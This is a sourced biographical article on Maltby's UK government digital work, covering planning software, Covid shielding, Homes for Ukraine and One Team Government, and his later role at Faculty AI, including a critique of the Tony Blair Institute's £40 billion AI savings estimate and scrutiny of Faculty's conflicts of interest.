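People who wanted to build in England had to find out what the local planning rules allowed, and the information was hard to use. In 2018, researchers on Maltby's team found that the boundaries of planning areas were often available only as pictures in PDFs, so software could not easily determine whether a particular house fell inside them. Other facts were hard to find in long reports, exact values were missing, and users often did not know whether a council or some other body held the data.

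At first Maltby planned a national register of planning applications, possibly filled by copying data automatically from council websites. In June 2022 he set out the whole programme in MHCLG Digital's *Digital planning reform* (2022), which described a broader platform and no longer mentioned the register. His team wrote standards for the most important planning data, helped councils meet them, and indexed the resulting data so that anyone could find and download it in one place. Councils would continue to hold their own data. A prototype was already public, but it covered only some areas and datasets.

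The team also backed two pieces of open-source software, both of which had started in the Local Digital Fund. Lambeth, Southwark and Buckinghamshire councils helped to develop them:

- Reducing Invalid Planning Applications (RIPA), later called PlanX, turns national and local rules into a decision tree. An applicant works through the questions and learns where a proposal breaks the rules and how to change it. The first version dealt with a simpler question, whether a project needs planning permission at all.
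- The Back Office Planning System (BOPS) is for the council officers who receive the application. It shows them which of the fixed rules the proposal meets, so that they can spend their time on the questions that need judgement.

A separate fund paid councils to try products for consulting residents made by "PropTech" (property technology) companies. Watford, for example, put all its new major applications online for comment. Maltby expected councils to govern the open-source tools and private companies to sell services based on them. He did not want central government to become a software supplier. Its role was to change the market and, where necessary, regulate it, and a bill then in Parliament contained the legal powers.

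Eight planning authorities were adopting the software in June 2022. By January 2025, 18 councils had adopted RIPA, one of seven projects from the fund that spread. The evaluators did not list BOPS among these, so it is less certain how widely councils use it. The department's Digital Planning team now supports RIPA, and in 2026 MHCLG's *Digital Planning continuous funding* still offered money to existing planning projects, under a model similar to the one the Local Digital Fund had tried. This part of Maltby's work has lasted better than most of the fund's other projects, probably because a national team took it over. But 18 is a small share of England's councils, and most applicants still have to apply without RIPA.

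### Covid shielding and Homes for Ukraine

Maltby named the Covid shielding work and the Homes for Ukraine service among his proudest achievements at the department. His team played very different roles in the two.

In March 2020 the government told people at the highest risk from Covid-19 to stay at home, and offered them food, medicine and basic care. The housing department ran this programme, but GDS created and operated the digital service, according to the National Audit Office's *Protecting and supporting the clinically extremely vulnerable during lockdown* (2021). GDS got the job on 20 March and had a website and an automated phone line working three days later. The housing department had its own patient contact and data team on the programme, and the Government Digital Service's *The Clinically Extremely Vulnerable People Service* (2021) lists a member of that team as a speaker on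 a podcast about the service. It is unclear what Maltby's directorate contributed, and he gave Brecknell no details.

The programme delivered 4.7 million food boxes to about 510,000 people by August 2020. GDS gave a contact centre the details of 1.8 million people who had not registered, but the centre failed to register 815,000 of them. About 375,000 of those had missing or wrong phone numbers in their NHS records, and the rest declined, in some cases because they thought it was a nuisance call. The auditors could not establish whether shielding had reduced deaths, but thought it had probably helped.

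Maltby's department had a much more direct role in Homes for Ukraine, under which people in Britain offered rooms to refugees from the Russian invasion. Its digital team launched a registration site in six days in March 2022, and more than 100,000 people signed up within 24 hours, according to MHCLG Digital's *Homes for Ukraine* (2024). The site ran on an existing platform for campaign websites, which dxw had built with GDS in 2016 (dxw's *Building and supporting services that improve lives*, 2022). Another supplier, Made Tech, worked with the department to build a first version of the wider service in two weeks (Made Tech's *Homes for Ukraine*).

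Councils had to check the hosts and their homes, which was harder than collecting offers. They needed visa applications from the Home Office, arrivals data from Border Force and the offers from the public, so the department commissioned a platform that brought these together. Its researchers also talked to guests and sponsors, which led to a rematching service for Ukrainians who had to move because their hosting arrangement had changed. By December 2024 about 159,400 people had come to the UK through the scheme.

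In its rush, the department relied on a data platform owned by a supplier, and it later had to build a replacement that it could control. Buying a ready-made platform was reasonable in the first weeks of a war, but the department kept paying for it for three years. MHCLG Digital's *From emergency to sustainability* (2026) reports that the replacement went live in September 2025 and was already saving millions of pounds a year in running costs.

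### Policy and digital staff in one team

Maltby's main argument in these years was that policy officials and digital staff should work in one team from the start. He had taken it up before he became Chief Digital Officer, through One Team Government. This network of reformers grew out of conversations between the officials Kit Collingwood and James Reeve, and held a large open meeting in London on 29 June 2017. Edgar, who attended, credits Maltby with "prototyping" the manifesto in *Perhaps the end of the beginning*, and names Collingwood and Janet Hughes among the organisers of the day. Maltby claimed only a small role in the movement.

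The six points of his draft One Team Government manifesto were that officials should be curious and practical about reform, care about how citizens experience a policy or service, talk freely across organisations, adopt the tools and habits of the internet era, use data in their decisions, and deliver in small, repeated steps. By March 2019 the movement had seven principles, which kept much of the draft and added a commitment to diversity and inclusion.

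Maltby argued for joint policy and digital teams because he thought policy makers often assume the world will be more stable than it turns out to be. Digital teams expect to be wrong at first, so they release something early, watch how people use it and change it. He believed policy work could adopt this approach, and gave Local Digital as his example.

He also set a limit on the argument, writing that "democracy is bigger than user needs." Digital teams judge a service by whether it meets its users' needs, which is usually enough for renewing a licence. But policy often has to settle a conflict between groups with different interests. In a planning dispute, for instance, the person who wants to build and the neighbour who objects both have a claim, and research into their needs will not decide between them. Maltby thought digital staff should learn from policy officials, who are practised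 at such trade-offs.

By 2023 he thought only half of the change had happened. He told Brecknell that government had "nailed straightforward transactional services", and cited Homes for Ukraine as proof that it could build one within days. The speed of both emergency services supports this claim. He also said that government knew how to make the right data available at the right time, which is harder to reconcile with the shielding programme's phone numbers.

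Maltby was much less satisfied with policy making. He had expected the internet to change how government worked as deeply as it had changed whole industries, but ten years later the change was "nowhere close" to that. Too often, policy officials still settled the plan with ministers and then handed it to the digital team. He tried to do better with planning reform, where the two groups did work together. A member of the planning software team recalled in TPXimpact's *Transforming the planning system* that the team had been able to "piggyback" on a strong political push for planning reform, and that it eventually moved out of the digital directorate. Digital staff would not have had that opportunity in most other areas of policy.

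## Work and public statements at Faculty since 2022

### Leaving government

Maltby left the housing department in November 2022 and joined Faculty that month as Director of AI Transformation in Government. The following year he told Brecknell that he had stayed in the civil service far longer than he planned. He had originally asked for a two-year contract, but people kept giving him interesting work. By 2022 the department saw its digital team as normal and the team was recruiting good people, so he felt it needed him less than it had at the start, and he wanted to leave while things were going well.

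He also said he was a civil service reformer who needed to recharge his "reforming batteries". He said a new generation of digital and data change was coming, and that he had chosen to work on it from outside government, "at least for now".

Civil servants who take outside jobs must follow the Business Appointment Rules for one or two years after they leave, depending on their seniority. The rules aim to avoid any suspicion that a job is a reward for past favours, and to stop an employer gaining an unfair advantage from what a former official knows about its competitors or coming policy. DLUHC, the housing department, published its decisions on former deputy directors and directors. It issued none from April to June 2022 (DLUHC 2022). The lists for the next two quarters name three people in total, not including Maltby (DLUHC 2022; DLUHC 2023). No decision about him has been found, but one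 could be in another quarter's list, so it is unclear whether he applied or what conditions he had to meet.

His job at Faculty seems to have changed since then. The Org also lists him as Director of Public Services, and Maltby (2025) described himself on the social network Bluesky as running the company's public service teams. Neither source gives a date for the change.

### What Faculty does for government

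In *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech*, a Guardian report, Jolly (2025) describes Faculty as one of the most active sellers of AI services in the UK. Faculty resells other companies' models, notably OpenAI's, and advises governments and businesses on how to use them, but it does not develop its own. On its *Public Services* page, it offers help at every stage, from choosing a tool to spreading it across an organisation, and advertises teams that combine data scientists with practitioners "from the heart of government", a description that fits Maltby.

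Maltby explained this work in an interview with Apolitical, a learning network for public servants. The interview is undated, but he said that Faculty had been operating for ten years, and the company was founded in 2014, so he probably gave it in about 2024. Faculty had begun by helping government analysts find evidence for ministers' policy decisions. By the time of the interview it was concentrating on routine decisions inside public services, and he listed four kinds of work:

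- Finding outliers in large datasets. An unusual pattern can be a sign of fraud, terrorism or someone spreading dangerous material on social media.
- Predicting demand. Faculty helped develop an early warning system for Covid-19 that looked three weeks ahead, so that the health service could send protective equipment to places before they needed it. Similar forecasts can help managers of emergency departments.
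- Routing casework. Software sorts incoming cases and sends each one to the right official. Maltby thought this mattered because backlogs were growing and tight budgets had made departments reluctant to improve their old systems.
- Generative AI, which produces text and other content. Here he said only that Faculty was working out how it might affect daily work in government.

The warning system is the only finished product Maltby named. Accenture (2026) also cited it when it bought Faculty. Faculty built the system during the pandemic, almost certainly before Maltby arrived, so it is evidence of the company's abilities rather than of his work there.

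### His views on AI in government

Maltby told Apolitical that government had backlogs, tight budgets and little prospect of hiring more civil servants, and that years of digital reform had left much of its casework unchanged. He thought AI could automate much of the administration and, though he admitted it sounded paradoxical, that this could make services more human by giving staff more time for work that needs empathy. He expected generative AI to eventually allow new kinds of service, such as personal tutoring for far more people than had ever had it.

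A department can use the time it saves to have longer conversations with claimants, which would make its services more human, or to cut its wage bill, as a department short of money will be tempted to do. Maltby talked about moving resources to where people needed them but did not explain how a service would keep its savings.

The first risk he described was bias. Machine learning systems learn from past data, so they can repeat and amplify past discrimination. He worried that enthusiasm for more sophisticated tools would make people less careful in using them. He thought the problem needed constant vigilance because all data carries some bias. He did not say who should have the power to stop a biased system. Clarke had found a similar gap in the 2016 ethical framework from Maltby's GDS programme.

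Maltby called worries about artificial general intelligence and superintelligence (AI that matches or far exceeds human ability across most tasks) "valid" and said they deserved attention, but that they should not distract from bias and discrimination, which he considered immediate problems. He did not discuss how likely the dangers from such AI were, or whether governments could work on both sets of problems.

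Maltby has become a little more worried about jobs over time, or at least more specific. In 2023 he told Brecknell that he had seen short-lived trends come and go, but that some large language models would "profoundly affect many of our jobs". In the later interview he said that new technology had hurt some workers in the short term without reducing employment in the long run, but that large language models could put pressure on certain jobs in the coming years. He saw early evidence of this in some sectors and wanted governments to plan for disruption, including through retraining.

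He returned to the subject on 9 July 2025, when many people he followed on Bluesky were dismissive of a "futurist" article about AI and jobs. Maltby thought "futurist" a silly term, but in the first of six posts he took what he called a contrary view, that it was a sensible time for scenario planning. Scenario planning means preparing for several possible futures without assuming which one will happen, so a government can prepare for large job losses even if it thinks them unlikely.

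In *Using AI to build a thriving public sector*, an undated article for The MJ, a magazine for council managers, Maltby began with the shortage of public sector workers. He cited an official estimate that more than six million people work in public services, nearly one in five UK jobs, and said demand was still outpacing supply. He added that training new staff takes years and that too few people were joining to replace those who retire. He concluded that the country could not solve the shortage by hiring alone, and presented AI as a way for councils to do more with the money and people they had.

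His two positions are compatible, because there can be a shortage of care workers while there is a surplus of office workers. Councils may not be able to adopt AI quickly enough to help, since few Local Digital Fund projects had spread to other councils.

Maltby still thinks that how government organises its staff is a large part of the problem. He told Brecknell that defence and national security bodies were used to testing a new technology and then adopting the useful parts at scale, but that domestic departments were not. In the Apolitical interview, he hoped AI would move out of specialist analysis and into everyday services, which would require digital teams to learn to commission and build algorithms themselves. He also wanted policy officials to think about how AI would change the parts of society they oversee, so that it did not surprise them.

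In July 2025 Maltby responded on Bluesky to a paper on restructuring the state by Peter Makeham, one of the best directors general he had worked for. He shared Makeham's frustrations but would bring policy, operations and digital staff together around each service, rather than separate them as Makeham would. The next day he told his old colleagues from the GDS registers team that a large government service had named the lack of an authoritative list of local authorities among its current problems. They had tried to provide one ten years earlier, and he joked that he was weeping quietly in the corner. His plans for AI assume data that some services were still far from having.

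### The Tony Blair Institute paper

On 20 May 2024, shortly before a general election, Faculty and the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, the former prime minister's policy organisation, published *Governing in the Age of AI* (Macon-Cooney, Kakkad and colleagues, 2024). The paper recommended that the next government set up an AI unit in Downing Street, link data across departments and pay AI specialists at least 75% of the market rate. It described a future in which every citizen has a digital assistant for dealing with the state and every official works with a team of AI helpers.

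The paper lists Maltby as one of 11 contributors but does not identify what each of them did. Its summary attributes the main estimate, £40 billion a year in productivity gains, to the institute's own analysis. Some recommendations resemble causes he had worked for, such as opening the Postcode Address File and increasing funding for council projects as they succeed, but there is no evidence that he wrote them.

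The estimate is based on a finding by the Central Digital and Data Office, a government team, that AI could automate about a third of tasks. Macon-Cooney and colleagues applied this proportion to public sector spending on staff, excluding local government. They assumed the gains would build up between 2025 and 2029 and adjusted them for inflation.

| Step in the calculation | Amount |
|---|---|
| Public sector staff costs in 2022/23, without local government | £176.2 billion |
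| About a third of those costs | £58 billion a year |
| Total gain over five years, after phasing in and inflation | £199.7 billion |
| Average gain | About £40 billion a year |
| Highest estimate of costs over five years | £9.2 billion |
| Average gain minus average cost | About £38 billion a year |

The last row does not appear in the paper. The paper gives £40 billion as the gain after costs, but that is the average before costs, though the difference is small. About half of the £9.2 billion would pay for computing power. The total excludes replacing old government IT, which might cost another £10 billion, because the contributors expected lower maintenance bills to cover it.

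How the calculation converts tasks into money matters much more. Automating a third of tasks saves a third of staff costs only if those tasks take up a third of paid time and nobody has to check the results. Also, according to *Harder better faster stronger* by the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a charity that researches poverty, the office's estimate was about the civil service. The calculation applied it to a much larger workforce that includes nurses and teachers. The foundation added that it is notoriously difficult to make accurate estimates for a new technology.

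Blair and Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, wrote in the foreword that government could save up to £40 billion a year with technology that already existed. A productivity gain becomes a cash saving only if government employs fewer people than it otherwise would. If staff use the time saved for work that needs empathy, as Maltby hoped, the public gets a better service but the wage bill stays the same.

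A smaller example in the paper has a similar weakness. Macon-Cooney and colleagues proposed clearing the backlog of new claims for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, in ten months or less, at an extra processing cost of under £100,000. They assumed that officials would make 30% more decisions each month and that running the AI model would cost about 10p per claim. The 10p does not cover building the system, training staff or correcting mistakes.

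The paper also urged government to work with private AI firms on most of the tools. Faculty sells this kind of work, so it stood to gain if ministers took the advice.

Direct criticism of the paper is scarce. A 2024 blog post, *Lies, damn lies, and business cases for AI hype*, traced the paper's claim that businesses using AI tools are 40% more efficient to a survey of business executives that Google Cloud, which sells AI, had sponsored. This is a good reason to distrust the claim, but the £40 billion figure does not depend on it.

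Other researchers have questioned this kind of estimate without naming the paper. Two months after the paper came out, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI in the public sector* (2024) found little evidence that the hoped-for savings were appearing in practice. The institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, pointed out that nobody in government had a full picture of which AI tools it was using or whether they worked. Markson's *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (2026) reported that the institute returned to the subject in May 2026. Its researchers found that many estimates left out the lifetime cost of AI, and that most studies measured time or money but not whether services improved. They also criticised industry involvement in the research.

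Margetts, Dorobantu and Bright (2024), in *How to Build Progressive Public Services with Data Science and Artificial Intelligence*, were more hopeful but used a narrower measure. They counted about one billion transactions a year between citizens and the UK government, of which AI could largely automate around 120 million, or 12%. The 12% figure does not refute the estimate of a third, which is a share of staff tasks rather than transactions, but it shows how much the answer depends on what researchers count. They most feared growing inequity, for instance if services moved to chatbots while more than a million children and their families lacked a suitable device or connection at home.

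Neither the institute nor Faculty appears to have answered the criticism of the May paper. A better-known dispute concerned a later Tony Blair Institute paper, whose headline figure of 40% is easy to confuse with the £40 billion. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) called the 40% figure unreliable because the researchers had used ChatGPT to judge which jobs AI could do. The institute replied that it had trained its own version of the model, according to *The Tony Blair Institute 'did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results'*.

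### Scrutiny of Faculty's government work

The press has paid more attention to Faculty's dual role of supplying the government and testing AI for it. Since 2023 the company has tested AI for the AI Safety Institute, the government body that examines advanced models. In January 2025 Jolly reported that Faculty was also developing AI for military drones. A defence industry partner had said that Faculty had experience putting AI models on unmanned aircraft. Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI* identified the partner as Hadean, a British start-up, and said their joint work included identifying subjects and tracking moving objects. Official disclosures showed that Faculty had at least £26.6 million of government contracts, with clients including the NHS and the Department for Education.

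Natalie Bennett, a Green peer, was seriously concerned that one company held so many government AI contracts while helping to test large language models. She compared Faculty to a poacher and a gamekeeper "doing both roles at the same time", according to a copy of the Guardian report on Rainbow Radio Online (2025). The government had previously said that Faculty had no conflict of interest because it did not develop its own model.

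That answer deals with only one kind of conflict. Faculty has a commercial relationship with OpenAI, whose models it resells and whose o1 model it tested before release. There is no evidence that this affected any test. The Guardian's owner, the Scott Trust, itself held a minority share in Faculty through an investment fund.

Faculty defended its record on AI safety, according to the Times of Chitral's *Concerns Raised Over Faculty AI's Work with Defense Industry* (2025). Its representative van der Lem was more relaxed in an interview with Sifted, a news site about European start-ups. He said many people had treated the Guardian story as an advert and got in touch, pleased that a British company was helping to protect Britain. He did not address Bennett's complaint about testing, which was directed at the company rather than at Maltby.

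### His present role

On 6 January 2026, Accenture, a consulting and technology company with about 784,000 staff, agreed to buy Faculty. Bloomberg Law's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) described the purchase as part of Accenture's effort to recast itself as a leader in AI. The companies did not disclose the price. They completed the deal on 16 March, when more than 400 Faculty staff joined Accenture and Warner became Accenture's chief technology officer while continuing to lead Faculty.

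Accenture did not mention Maltby in its announcement. The latest dated evidence of his job is a copy of his Bluesky page from November 2025, four months before the sale, where he wrote "I run the public service teams at Faculty AI". It is not known whether he has kept that role under Accenture.
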